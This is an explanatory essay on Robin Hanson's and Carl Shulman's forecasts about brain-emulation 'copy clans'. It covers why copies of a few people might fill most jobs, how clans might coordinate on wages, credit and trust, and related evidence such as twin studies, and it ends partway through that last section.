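# Copy clans in the economics of brain emulation, and whether the forecasts fit copied AI systems

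## What brain emulations are and what a copy clan is

A whole-brain emulation, or *em*, is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one. The idea interests economists because software is cheap to copy. If a skilled worker could be run as a program, an employer could have a million copies of her for the price of the computers. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and the researcher Carl Shulman have written most of the small literature, begun in 1994, on how those copies would affect the labour market and each other.

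All the copies descended from one original human make up a *clan*. Two claims about clans are easy to confuse. The first is that copies of a few originals would do most of the work, and the second is that copies of the same person would act together as a bloc. Either could be true without the other. Copies of one woman might make up nine in ten of a city's lawyers and still undercut each other, while a clan of only fifty could vote, borrow and strike together.

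### From brain to program

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) describes a procedure for emulating a brain, and the description has changed little since. Technicians take a brain apart, identify each small unit in it (a synapse, a cell or a cluster of cells), record the unit's internal state and connections, and run models of all the units together on a computer. Each model only has to be good enough for the whole to respond to a given input as the original brain would. Nobody has to understand the brain's larger organisation. Hanson compares the job to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if she understands the language it is written in. The comparison also implies that the people running an emulation would have a copy of somebody's whole memory and temperament but little idea how to alter either.

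*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "emulation" only for a model that matches a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail. It contrasts this with a language model trained on a person's diary. Such a model could write like that person, but a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain behind it. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

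Emulating a brain requires a scanner, a model of each type of cell and a large enough computer. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) argues that the amount of warning people get would depend on which of these arrives last. They would see the change coming if computers or scanners came last, but a breakthrough in cell models could take them by surprise.

Cell models were also the weakest part of a recent, much-publicised demonstration. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks, grooms itself and feeds. The company's co-founder called it the first embodied whole-brain emulation with several behaviours, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains how much of the underlying brain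 model came from a real fly. The modellers took the wiring and the number of contacts between neurons from a scan, and used machine learning to guess the transmitter in each synapse. They gave every neuron in the brain the same firing threshold, time constant and membrane resistance, because nobody can measure these cell by cell.

The model was crude, but it traced a path from sugar-sensing neurons to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. When experimenters activated the predicted cells in live flies, some of the predictions held and some failed. But any fruit fly feeds and grooms. The clan forecasts depend on one person's own judgement, memories and attachments surviving the transfer, which is a far harder test of the cell models.

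In September 2026 an international team published a wiring map of a male fruit fly's entire brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons and 124 million synaptic connections, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Zanichelli and colleagues place mouse and human brain emulation at the proof-of-concept stage. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain in their survey is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex. Even *Building Brains on a Computer*, an optimistic essay from Asimov Press, puts the first human emulation a few decades away and rules it out in the next few years.

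### One lawyer, many copies

Hanson's example in 1994 was a contract lawyer. Suppose she is a 40-year-old named Ruth, and a laboratory scans her once. Ruth is called the *original*.

The scan yields a file. Anyone with the file and a suitable computer can run it as an emulation that remembers Ruth's life up to the scan. A stored snapshot of this kind is a *saved state*, and a running emulation can keep producing new ones. Hanson estimates in *The Age of Em* that emulations could afford to archive themselves at least every five minutes of their own experience. If the machine is destroyed, its owner can start the latest saved state on another machine, and Ruth loses at most five minutes. She can also move to Singapore by having her file sent over a network. Thieves could copy the file too, and Hanson warned in the 1994 essay that an emulation who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with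 millions of illicit copies working as slaves in hidden places.

Starting a second emulation from the same saved state produces a *copy*. The two are identical at first, but they then have different experiences, and the differences that build up between them are their *divergence*.

Suppose the first emulation of Ruth splits into two copies, and one spends a year studying shipping law while the other studies patent licensing. A firm then starts 600 copies from the shipping lawyer's saved state and 400 from the patent lawyer's. The firm has paid for only one year of shipping training to get those 600 lawyers. All 1,002 emulations belong to Ruth's clan. The shipping lawyers form a *subclan*, a group whose members split from the rest at the same point and so share more history with each other. Any two shipping lawyers share Ruth's forty years and the year of shipping law, while a shipping lawyer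 and a patent lawyer share only the forty years. A subclan can contain smaller subclans. If one shipping lawyer learns Dutch and the firm starts fifty copies from her, those fifty form a subclan within the shipping lawyers' subclan.

Because copies are as easy to delete as to make, a clan can include very short-lived members called *spurs*. A spur is a copy made for a task of a few hours, then ended or retired to a much slower speed. Suppose one of the Ruths has three leases to read by evening. In the morning she splits off three spurs, and each reads one lease, writes a memo and stops at the end of the day. She has the memos but no memory of reading the leases. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work in an emulation economy. They would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but the worker would miss whatever she would have learned by doing the task herself.

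Whether Ruth would go along with this depends on how she sees it. In 1994 Hanson contrasted people who would see such an ending as death with people who would see it as no worse than being too drunk to remember a party. He expected selection to favour the second group, since they would accept chances to copy themselves that the first group would turn down. This prediction is about which people get copied, so it gives no reason to think that most people scanned at random would share the second group's view.

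Emulations can also run at different speeds. Hanson estimates that the cost of running one is roughly proportional to its speed, from about a million times slower than a human to about a million times faster. At a thousand times human speed, Ruth's year of shipping law takes a little under nine hours of clock time. Each of those hours costs about a thousand times as much, so the year costs about the same as it would at ordinary speed. A retired copy running at a thousandth of human speed costs about a thousandth as much per hour and experiences roughly five weeks in a century.

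### From copy families to clans, 1994 to 2018

In a 1994 essay in the magazine *Extropy*, Hanson used the words "uploads" and "families" for what he later called ems and clans. He was already confident that if even a few able emulations would copy themselves for low pay, copies of one person could come to make up a large share of a trade. He left open how copies would behave toward one another, writing that "some families of copies might be very loyal, while others might fight constantly".

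The rest of the essay gives reasons to expect both outcomes. Lenders might refuse credit to an emulation if any other copy in the family had deliberately defaulted, which would give the copies a stake in each other's behaviour. A family might also centralise decisions about how many copies to make, to keep up the price of its labour. But Hanson also supposed that someone in a family of a million would try harder to be different, in values as well as in other ways. He cited identical twins, claiming that they differ more when they live together than when they grow up apart. He also told readers who hoped to be copied many times to ask themselves whether they could get along with people like themselves, which implies that some might not.

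The bioethicist James Hughes attacked the essay in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, where he called its future a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson and Hughes debated it by email in March and April 2006, and the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* printed an edited transcript the following year. They disagreed about redistribution and regulation, and the debate introduced the clan as a unit for measuring wealth. Hughes wanted to tax the rich to help the poor, and Hanson asked who would count as poor. Ruth's thousand copies, each earning barely enough to keep running, would be among the poorest individuals in the city, but her clan would be among the richest if wealth were measured by the number of copies a clan could support. Her copies would therefore receive money if the government measured wealth by individual, but might not if it measured wealth by clan.

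Carl Shulman's 2010 paper made the strongest claim about how copies would behave. Shulman described groups of copies, which he called superorganisms, whose members would each sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. *The Age of Em* followed in June 2016, and a revised paperback in June 2018 added four sections and 18 per cent more text. In the book, Hanson expects emulations to be loyal to their clans and to trust them more than people now trust families or identical twins. Clans would borrow, bargain over wages, take part in politics and take legal responsibility for their members. But he also lists the fragmentation of clans among the variations on his main scenario.

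### How *The Age of Em* reaches its forecasts

Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap to make, then applies standard social and natural science, mainly economics, to a world that contains them. Where a value is unknown, he uses the most likely one, or a simple one that makes further analysis easier. The result is a single, consistent scenario, but its detail can mislead. A reader may accept all the economics in the book and still doubt the outcome, because any errors in the starting assumptions carry through to the later steps.

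A few of those assumptions matter most for clans. One is Hanson's assumption that engineers will still understand the brain too poorly to usefully redesign an emulated mind, and will have only a limited set of tweaks. Every copy of Ruth therefore remains recognisably Ruth, and an employer who wants a more obedient lawyer has to scan somebody else. If engineers could edit minds freely, clan membership would reveal much less about how a copy will behave. Hanson also supposes that other kinds of artificial intelligence will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive, so demand for emulated labour would last a long time. Nothing in current emulation research suggests that emulations will arrive before other AI passes that point.

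Hanson also assumes competitive markets, which is in tension with his claim about how clans behave. A clan that decides centrally how many copies to make is acting like a cartel. If Ruth's were the only clan of good shipping lawyers, it could limit its numbers and keep its fees high. Hanson noted in 1994 that his argument needs enough willing emulations that they cannot conspire to keep wages high. So pay will fall as he expects only if loyal clans have many rivals in each trade.

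The remaining assumption is that regulation is light and, above all, that no government rations copying. In the 2006 exchange, Hughes favoured strong regulatory action to slow the transition. Hanson replied that keeping emulations' wages well above the cost of making them would require population controls far harsher than China's, which would prevent the vast majority of emulations from existing. In *The Age of Em*, he grants that strong global coordination could restrict copying, but thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage. He also thinks a ban in one country would only delay emulations, because they would appear somewhere else.

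## Why copies of a few people would fill most jobs

The forecast that a few originals would supply most labour rests on an argument about market entry. People keep making copies as long as a copy can earn enough to cover its costs. The extra workers push wages down until only copies of the most productive originals can do so. This would happen even if the copies did not like each other or know about each other.

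### A loan for one more copy

Hanson began in 1994 by asking whether his contract lawyer would agree to be copied if somebody else paid for it. To keep other motives out, he supposed that she does not care whether more people like her exist. She also keeps everything the two cannot share, such as her spouse, her paintings and her present job, so the copy starts with none of them. She might agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends largely on whether a lawyer's wage would cover some minimum standard of living.

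The copy does not need savings, because she can borrow the whole price of her hardware and repay it out of her wages. If a lawyer earns 150 a year and running Ruth costs 100, with 60 going to loan repayments on the computer and 40 to energy, cooling and communication, the copy has 50 a year left. Hanson notes that the money for the hardware could come from the original or from anyone else, and that the deal might be closer to a joint investment than to a simple loan.

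But each new lawyer slightly lowers lawyers' wages. Ruth may dislike the competition or enjoy the company, and either feeling changes the lowest income at which she will agree to another copy. If she stops at 140 and a rival will accept 105, the rival keeps copying. Wages end up near the lowest figure that any capable emulated lawyer will accept. Lawyers who hold out for more lose their jobs, even though the total number of lawyers has grown.

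Wages would not fall below the *subsistence wage*, the pay that just covers the cost of running a copy, because lenders would lose money on any copy who earned less. Hanson concedes that few people today would work for that little, but he expects lenders to seek out the few able people who would, because they are the most likely to repay. Their copies would share this attitude, so after enough rounds of copying, most lawyers would be people who find such a life worth living.

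The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing *The Age of Em* for Econlib in 2016, quoted the passage in which Hanson links this to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Caplan calls Malthus's theory a colossal failure for biological humans, but thinks it applies once people can copy minds like software. A human worker takes about twenty years to raise and train, whereas factories could make emulations as fast as they make computers. In the quoted passage, Hanson again assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves and that they do not collude.

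### What a growth model adds

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put the fall in wages into a standard growth model. Output is

*Y = A · Lᵅ · Kᵝ · Mᵞ*

where *A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is all other capital. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Labour is the sum of human workers *H* and machine workers *U*, and emulations are one kind of machine worker.

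While computers cost too much for machine workers to be worth building, *U* is zero and the competitive wage is *αY/H*. This wage rises with output per person, as wages have in the industrial era. Once machine workers are worth building, investors fund them until they earn the same return as ordinary computers. The wage then equals *(I − p) · P*, where *P* is the price of a computer, *I* is the interest rate and *p* is the rate at which that price changes (negative when it falls). If *I* and *p* hold steady, wages fall at the same rate as computer prices. In Hanson's example, computer prices and wages both halve every two years, while annual growth in output rises from 4.3 to 45 per cent.

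Food does not get cheaper as computers do, so human wages could fall below what a human needs to live on. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human work. It uses a simpler function, *Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ*, in which the wage is *a · A · Lᵃ⁻¹ · Kᵇ*. When *a* is below one, adding labour (*L*) to a fixed stock of capital (*K*) lowers the wage. If *a* is 0.6, a thousand times as much labour cuts the wage to about a sixteenth. The drop is smaller if capital grows too. In Hanson's model, human wages can even keep rising if people place a high enough value on services only humans can provide.

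The machine workers in Hanson's model are interchangeable. The model therefore supports the forecast that wages would fall, but it can't predict whose copies would get the jobs, because that depends on differences between the people copied.

### How a small lead wins a whole trade

Suppose that any emulation costs 100 a year to run and that there are two emulated lawyers, A and B. In a year, a copy of A drafts 110 contracts and a copy of B drafts 100. At a price of 2 per contract, A earns 220 and B earns 200, so lenders will finance copies of both. The new copies draft more contracts and the price drops. When it reaches 1, a copy of B earns 100 and nobody gains by making another. A copy of A still earns 110, so people keep copying A until the price falls to about 0.91 and she earns 100. B now earns about 91 and cannot pay for her hardware, so its owner will run A on it instead.

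A's copies end up with the whole trade, but each of them only breaks even, because her 10 per cent advantage goes to the clients as lower contract prices. *Book Review*, a 2016 essay on *The Age of Em* from the blog Slate Star Codex, makes the same argument from the employer's side. A company with a thousand openings for programmers can find one very able, hard-working person and copy her a thousand times, and it has no reason to copy anyone but the best.

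"Best" here means the highest output per unit of hardware, not the most talent. An emulation uses hardware while she rests, so somebody who works twelve hours a day can beat a slightly quicker colleague who works eight. Willingness to be deleted also matters. In an example from *Book Review*, a surgeon gets one full night's sleep and her employer then copies her. Each copy operates until she tires, then the employer deletes her and starts another from the same rested state, so the employer pays for only one night's sleep. An equally good surgeon who refused to be deleted would need hardware for eight hours of sleep in every twenty-four, and would lose the work.

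Copying would also remove most of the extra pay that people now earn for being clever or healthy, since the most skilled emulations can be as plentiful as any others. In the passage on Econlib, Hanson infers that employers who now hire few lawyers because they are expensive would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

A's copies could keep part of their advantage if they acted together. If they stopped copying while the price was just below 1, B still could not enter and each copy of A would earn nearly 110. Hanson estimated this premium in *Boost For Being Best*, a draft of new text for the paperback. He assumed that employers can choose from ten billion people whose productivity varies as wages do today. The best person at a task would be four to five times as productive as the median, but only a little over 3 per cent more productive than the runner-up. The leading clan could use that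 margin to take about 20 extra minutes of leisure a day. Hanson thinks this is an underestimate, partly because real abilities probably have a thicker upper tail than his distribution and competition is probably less than perfect.

A gap of 3 per cent may be too small to produce the winner-take-all result. An employer who cannot measure a lawyer's output that precisely, or who would spend more than 3 per cent on changing suppliers, has little reason to drop B. The argument is strongest where output is easy to count and employers replace workers often.

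### Training as a fixed cost

Training strengthens the case for concentration, because a clan pays for it once, however many copies it then makes. Suppose training an emulation to specialize in shipping law costs 1,000,000. That is 100,000 per copy if the clan makes ten copies, and 1 per copy if it makes a million. Over a fifty-year career, with no interest and running costs of 100 a year, each copy would have to earn 2,100 a year to cover her costs in the clan of ten, but only 100.02 in the clan of a million. B could therefore be twice as able as A and still lose to her if B's backers could place only ten copies while A's could place a million.

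A lower training cost per copy protects a large clan only while its rivals stay small. If lenders expected B to take over the whole trade, they would expect to recover the cost of her training at 1 per copy too, and would have good reason to fund it.

A large clan can also afford to experiment with training. Hanson expects emulations to want productivity to vary widely among trainees but little among workers. Ruth's clan could train ten copies in different ways and make a million copies of the best one. The training bill rises to 10,000,000, still only 10 per working copy.

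But if every shipping lawyer charged only her running cost, nobody would recover the cost of training her. In 1994 Hanson compared trained emulations to software, which sells for well above the cost of one more copy because the developer has to recover the cost of writing it. Wages in any trade that takes much training would therefore have to stay somewhat above subsistence, which would require something to stop trained copies from undercutting each other.

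### Why a thousand clans and not one

*The Age of Em* uses the number 1,000 in its forecasts of both wages and clans. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time technicians have scanned 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful tweaks, or small adjustments, to an emulated mind. These figures reflect a judgement about how much variety is needed before no trade depends on a scarce specialist. If every tweak worked on every person, employers would have a million kinds of worker to choose from. A factor of four is also a wide band. If running costs were 100, wages of 101 and 400 would both fit the forecast, but copies earning those wages would have very different lives.

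Hanson also expects competition to leave most wages with the 1,000 most productive clans once employers can choose from most of humanity. A thousand originals would be about one person in eight million, and Hanson describes them as roughly as elite as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. The forecast relies on slightly better clans winning all the work in a trade, and on large clans spreading training costs over many copies. It also relies on familiarity favouring the leading clans. Each would go by a single name, like "John", and they would know each other well and discriminate against less common clans, so a newcomer of equal ability would start at a disadvantage.

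None of these mechanisms fixes the number of clans at a thousand. Hanson has suggested a few hundred at other times, and in 1994 he thought a few dozen possible under some conditions. The figure of a thousand makes more sense as an order of magnitude than as a precise estimate.

There would be more than one clan because the best lawyer is unlikely to be the best pilot. In the illustration, B loses the contract work to A, but if B is 10 per cent better than A at surgery, B's copies become the surgeons. The number of clans depends on how many kinds of work there are and how much people's rankings differ from one kind to another. Useful tweaks reduce the number, since a tweak that made A a good surgeon would let her clan take over surgery too.

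Several clans can also share one trade if employers value different ways of thinking. A second copy of Ruth who checks a contract will probably miss whatever the first one missed. A slightly weaker lawyer with other habits may catch it, which makes her a more valuable second reader. Hanson acknowledged in 1994 that a large family of copies might do badly in trades that reward creativity. He thought contract law might favour such a family, because a client who had dealt with one copy would know what to expect from the rest. In *The Age of Em* he expects work teams to combine members of similar age and background but different thinking styles and sources of information. He also compares occupations with product categories, in which a few firms usually hold most of the market, and doubts that any one clan would make up more than a third of all emulations.

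### A head start

A clan might also lead because its original was scanned early. Hanson described two conditions under which this could happen. One is that scanning a new brain costs far more than copying an existing emulation, so employers would rather copy one they already have. The other is that hardware is cheap enough to run even the earliest emulations very fast. These early emulations would then have more experience and lower costs than later ones, and employers would already know their work. Billions of copies of the first few dozen people scanned might fill almost every kind of job.

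At a thousand times human speed, an emulation who starts three months before her rivals would have a lead of 250 years of experience. Hanson argued that attempts to delay the technology would make this worse, because computers would keep getting cheaper and the first emulations would start out faster. This was partly why he wanted research to speed up.

Hanson's later book, *The Age of Em*, also gives a reason to doubt that the lead would last. He expects emulated minds to become inflexible as they age and to stop being competitive within a few centuries of experience, so after 250 years the early emulation may be close to retirement. Her clan can restart her from a younger saved state, but that copy lacks the later experience. The clan would keep its reputation and customers, which may matter more than the head start in skill.

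The first people scanned need not be the most able. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain and to be of people at the peak of their careers. He expects young people, who learn better, to follow later. In 1994 he thought many of the first might be cryonics patients, people whose bodies or brains were frozen after death, if the law made it easier to experiment on them. If the first people scanned kept their lead, a few clans would still do most of the work, but those clans would not be copies of the best people in ten billion.

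### Taxes, refusals and cartels

Suppose a government charges 50 a year for every copy. A now costs 150 to run, so people copy her only until her earnings fall to 150. B then earns about 136, which still doesn't cover her costs. The tax makes contracts more expensive and reduces the number of working lawyers, but they are all still copies of A. Hanson preferred a tax like this to a ban, with the proceeds compensating people who would otherwise lose from the transition.

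A licence for each copy would have much the same effect if owners could trade licences, because A's backers could outbid B's for every one. But if each original could have only ten copies, a trade with 1,000 jobs would need 100 originals. That rule would be expensive because each clan would have to recover its training costs from ten workers.

Some people's refusal to be copied would do little to stop copies of a few others from filling most jobs. If A refuses, copies of B do the work instead and clients pay 10 per cent more. Suppose only one person in a thousand agreed to be copied, and willingness was unrelated to ability. That would leave ten million candidates out of ten billion, and on the distribution in *Boost For Being Best*, the best of them would still be between three and four times as productive as the median. Refusal would matter more if the ablest people were also the least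 willing. Even then, one able person in each trade who agreed would be enough to bring wages down, and Hanson expects some emulations to let anyone copy and run them.

A clan might instead limit its own numbers to keep its wages up, but other clans restrict how high it can push them. If A's copies held out for 130, B could earn about 118 and would return to the trade. Getting A's own copies to keep to the agreed wage is harder, because any of them can take an extra job by accepting a little less.

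Workers without a union sometimes solve this problem. *Coordination without Organization* (Breza, Kaur and Krishnaswamy, 2019) reports a field experiment with employers in 183 local labour markets in rural India. Although unemployment was high, only 1.8 per cent of farm workers would take a job below the prevailing wage when other workers could see their choice, compared with 26 per cent when the choice was private. Being seen evidently deterred many workers from accepting the lower wage, though most refused it even in private.

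A clan would need tighter control than these villages had. If 1.8 per cent of villagers undercut the wage, they can fill only a small share of the jobs, but a single copy of A who undercuts it could fill every vacancy in the trade if she can get hardware and copy herself. A clan that wants to keep its wage up therefore has to control copying as well as pay. Hanson's 1994 suggestion that decisions about copying be made centrally would give it that control, though he thought informal arrangements might be enough in some families.

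*Boost For Being Best* argues that clans unable to coordinate on wages would disappear, because they could not recover what they spent on training and marketing. If there is a way to enforce wage agreements, this is a reason to expect the surviving clans to have it, but it does not show that there is one. A firm could also recover the cost of training by owning a trained lawyer's saved state and deciding how many copies to run, in which case the copies would not need to coordinate.

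### From a share of the work to a clan that acts

In this argument, a clan makes a decision only when it tries to keep wages up. Otherwise, lenders choose whom to finance, employers choose whom to hire, and each copy decides for herself whether to take a job. A's copies could fill the whole trade while working for rival firms.

A large share of wages also doesn't give a clan much money to spend on a common cause. A million copies of A who each earn 100 a year have a combined income of 100 million, but they spend all of it on hardware and utilities. If they could keep their wages 3 per cent above cost, they would have 3 million a year to spend, but they would first have to be able to act together.

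Hanson made a similar point in 1994 when he asked whether emulations might seize power. He wrote that most societies contain groups that could take over by force if their members coordinated. His example was short people, who could in principle kill all the tall people but do not, partly because some of their best friends are tall and partly because nobody knows which group would be next. Likewise, if a clan held most of the jobs, its members would need a reason to put it ahead of their other ties, and there would have to be some way to hold them to a common decision.

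## The case that copies would form loyal clans

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects emulations to trust their clans enough to borrow, bargain, shop and take part in politics through them. This requires copies to have good reasons to trust each other, and arrangements that hold up when one copy could gain by cheating the rest.

### Knowing a copy from the inside

People who deal with strangers watch for signs of lying. Hanson warned in 1994 that emulations might show fewer of those signs, because they could have more conscious control over their faces. Someone could also torture an emulated mind without leaving physical evidence, so people might not notice that a business partner was acting under duress.

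Two copies of Ruth who split last month share forty years of memories, including the promises she broke and the excuses she made to herself, so each knows far more about the other than she could learn from a face. If one asks the other to look after some money for a week, she can judge the risk by considering what she would do with it herself. Her answer is good evidence because the two have the same temperament and nearly the same past. Hanson writes in his blog post *Cooperate or Specialize* that copy clans have even stronger reasons to cooperate than family clans, though he adds that firms and cities would be wary of clan nepotism.

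But knowing what a copy will do is a reason to trust her only if she will behave well. If a woman cheats her friends, her copies would know not to lend each other money. So the forecast depends on who gets copied. Hanson expects successful emulations to be unusually conscientious and agreeable, because such people are more productive. He also expects most of them to have a subjective age of 50 or more, and older people lie less and commit fewer crimes.

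He thinks competition would also select for people who are good at governing others like themselves. A manager who gives blunt orders in an ordinary firm may happen to have easy-going staff. But a clan's manager and staff share the same temperament, so copies of someone who gives blunt orders and resents receiving them would cause trouble at every level.

A clan could also test its members. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend time in simulations that they cannot tell apart from reality. If Ruth's clan wants to know whether she would take a bribe, it can start a copy from her latest saved state, put the copy in a simulated office and have someone offer her money. Ruth knows this, so when a real client offers her a bribe, she has to wonder whether it is a test. Hanson thinks this suspicion would make emulations especially loyal in unusual situations. It would do less to stop a lawyer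 from padding a bill, because nothing about an ordinary bill would make her suspect a test.

### Advice from other copies' lives

Clans would also be useful to their members. Hanson expects them to coach members through voices in their heads, using statistics from the lives of similar copies. Suppose Ruth is considering a job in Singapore, and 3,000 of her copies have already taken one there. If 2,400 of them quit within a year, she has a better forecast than a human could get from a survey, which averages over people with different temperaments and pasts.

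*Help Me Imagine*, another of Hanson's posts, applies the idea to marriage. If a firm copies a whole group of workers several times, the same married couple may exist in every group. A wife in one group would want to know how many of the other couples were still together and what they had fought about. Hanson suggests that the groups might deliberately keep their lives similar so that each could learn more from the rest. They might reorganise their work at the same time, watch the same films and eat the same dinners. They could overdo this, since a copy who does exactly the same things has almost nothing to teach. The most useful adviser to the wife would be a copy of her who had already tried what she was considering.

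Hanson expects work teams to develop their own cultures, which would make experience from one team less useful in another. Advice is also a fairly weak bond. It gives Ruth a reason to stay in good standing with her clan, but she could take the advice and care very little about the copies whose lives it came from.

### Buying, bargaining and voting as a clan

The clan's simplest job is consumer purchasing. If a thousand Ruths have the same taste in virtual apartments, one of them can try twenty and the others can rely on her choice. They can also ask for a lower price than one customer would get.

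When a clan bargains over work, its main asset is its reputation, since clients who know one copy know what to expect from the rest. Hanson expects clans to advertise the traits their members share, such as intelligence and drive. A clan might pay for one young member to do something impressive so many older copies could brag about it.

Clans might also buy shares in the firms where their members work. Suppose Ruth's clan owns a fifth of a shipping company, and one copy of Ruth finds a way to game her evaluation that brings her 10 in extra pay and costs the company 60. The clan gains 10 but loses 12 on its shares, so it wants her to stop. If it owned only a tenth, it would lose 6 and would prefer her to go ahead. Hanson expects such shareholdings and clan reputations to build trust between firms and clans. Workers could then concentrate on being useful rather than looking good in evaluations.

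Hanson noted in 1994 that a large family of copies would have obvious candidates to represent it in a legislature. He later suggested that competitive clans might commit to following decision markets, in which traders bet on what would happen under each option. Ruth's clan could use one to decide whether to train another 10,000 patent lawyers. It would choose the option that traders expected to bring more profit or long-term influence, so members would need to rely less on their leaders' judgement.

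These joint projects require members to get along, so Hanson expects clans to try to prevent their members from arguing or competing with each other. Members would also avoid meeting directly, because he thinks they would bond better that way, and a social gathering would include only one member of each clan. Ruth would take her clan for granted and put more energy into her identity as a member of her work team. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, describes emulation society as conformist and communal, with companions who are mostly near-identical copies or teammates from other established clans. The near-identical companions are hard to reconcile with Hanson's advice to keep copies apart. His precautions also suggest that he does not expect shared memories alone to prevent conflict.

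### When one copy defaults

If a copy deliberately defaults on a loan, lenders have a reason to refuse credit to her whole family, as Hanson suggested, because she could start a new copy of herself who had never borrowed anything.

Imagine a clan of 1,000 copies of Ruth who each earn just over 100 a year. Each has borrowed 300 to buy a computer that lasts six years. She repays 60 a year at 5.5 per cent interest, and utilities cost her another 40. One of them, Ruth 417, sells her computer in the week she gets it, has her file sent to a city where the lender cannot sue her, and keeps the 300.

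The lender first has to find out whether Ruth 417 meant to cheat, because it would learn much less about her siblings from an honest failure. Hanson expects archived copies to clarify what people knew and intended. An investigator could run a copy of Ruth 417 saved the day before the sale and question her about her plans.

If the default was deliberate, the lender has learned something about the other 999, because they have the same temperament and some may have split off after Ruth 417 first had the idea. If the lender keeps them as customers but raises their rate to 8 per cent, each will repay about 65 a year instead of 60 as their computers wear out and they take new loans. Together they will then pay about 4,800 more a year because Ruth 417 kept 300.

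They might not be able to afford it. If the leading clan is only about 3 per cent more productive than its nearest rival, a 5 per cent rise in its costs could make it lose the trade.

Repaying the debt themselves would cost the siblings much less, at 0.30 each. A lender could arrange this in advance by lending to the whole family, an alternative Hanson suggested. He noted that the law would have to allow either practice.

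The higher rates would not deter Ruth 417 unless she cares about her siblings or they can punish her. No single sibling would go to much trouble to stop her, since each would save only 5 a year. The clan would save thousands, enough to employ several inspectors at 100 a year each. But it can pay inspectors only if it can collect dues, and the inspectors would be useful only if the clan can punish members, for example by withdrawing its backing for their loans. Collective liability therefore gives a clan a reason to police its members, but the clan needs some form of government to do it.

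Inspection need not expose anyone's secrets. Hanson expects spurs to do auditing and police work. A spur could read a member's private records, report only the violations, and then end.

A clan with a shared reputation would probably punish more than crimes. Cato Unbound's *A Follow-Up Comment* (2014) compares how traditional human clans and modern states treat assault and working on the Sabbath. A clan's leader sees the two offences as similar because both shame the whole clan, whereas a modern state punishes Sabbath work only if a written law forbids it and an official catches the offender. Ruth's clan might likewise discipline a lawyer for being rude to a client, which no court would do.

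According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Kept Pre-Modern Credit Networks Afloat?*, pre-modern debtors needed relatives and friends who would vouch for them and guarantee their debts or help them when a payment fell due. One failure to pay could set off a chain of others. Daniel Defoe explained in the early eighteenth century that a person could falsely ruin someone's reputation just by refusing to answer a question about their character. In a clan that borrows on a shared reputation, a false rumour about one copy of Ruth could raise the interest rate for all of them.

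Refusing to lend to a whole clan after a single default would also become unworkable as clans grew. If each copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deliberately defaulting in a given year, a clan of 1,000 can expect one such default in a century, but a clan of a million can expect ten a year. A lender who applied the rule strictly would soon have no large clans as customers, even though their members were as honest as anyone else. Lenders would have to judge a clan by its default rate instead.

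Joint liability for debts has the opposite problem, because it gives members less reason to watch each other as the clan grows. In a clan of ten, the others would owe 33 each for Ruth 417's loan and would have good reason to watch her, but in a clan of a million they would owe only 0.0003 each and would have little reason to.

Hanson also considered collective responsibility for crimes, which he called viable, "though perhaps not optimal". He pointed out that if courts punished by fine, a clan could insure itself against its members' offences. The insurer would then take on much of the incentive to police the clan, and could charge more to clans that kept poor order.

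### A secret and a one-bit answer

Copying also lets a person win someone's trust without telling her everything. In *Bits Of Secrets*, Hanson imagines a person who wants to keep an associate away from a party because one of her exes will be there. Saying so would reveal that the ex is in town and is friendly with the host. Instead, the two of them copy themselves, and the copies go into a sealed box, which *The Age of Em* calls a safe. Inside, the person's copy explains everything to the associate's copy, which decides whether the reason is a good one and sends out "yes" or "no". The operator then erases the box and both copies, so the originals learn only that one-bit answer.

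The associate can believe the answer because it comes from a copy of herself made only a short time before.

Keeping the answer to one bit takes some care. If the box also reported the copy's confidence on a scale of 1 to 16, it would release up to four more bits. Before being copied, the associate could assign each number to one of sixteen people, and her copy could then use the scale to name the ex. The length of the conversation and traces of what the copies had looked up could also carry a message. Hanson therefore suggests running the box for a standard time, with hidden access to a standard set of sources, though the offer to use a box would still be a clue.

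A copy could also cheat inside the box, for example by revealing that her original has arranged to hurt the associate unless the answer is yes. Hanson would add an independent judge who is hard to hurt and could return "void" if she suspected a threat. To save money, people could bet on each box's answer and run only a small percentage of the boxes.

Hanson expects rulers to use safes to reassure wary citizens, and a clan's managers could do the same. If they asked the shipping lawyers to turn down a client but could not say why, a sceptical Ruth could send a spur into a safe with a manager's spur and get back a yes or no. *Reason* doubts that short-lived copies would accept being ended, though it grants that they would have little scope to rebel. A resentful spur in a safe could rebel only by sending the wrong answer.

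The two people in Hanson's example can belong to different clans. Each only has to trust her own newest copy, which is much easier than trusting a million copies who split off years ago. If safes were cheap, strangers could use them too, and clans would lose some of the advantage they get from members being able to trust each other's word.

### What twins can show

The nearest human evidence comes from identical twins, who share their genes and usually their upbringing. Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, had pairs of twins play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate or compete. Each player earns more by competing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both compete.

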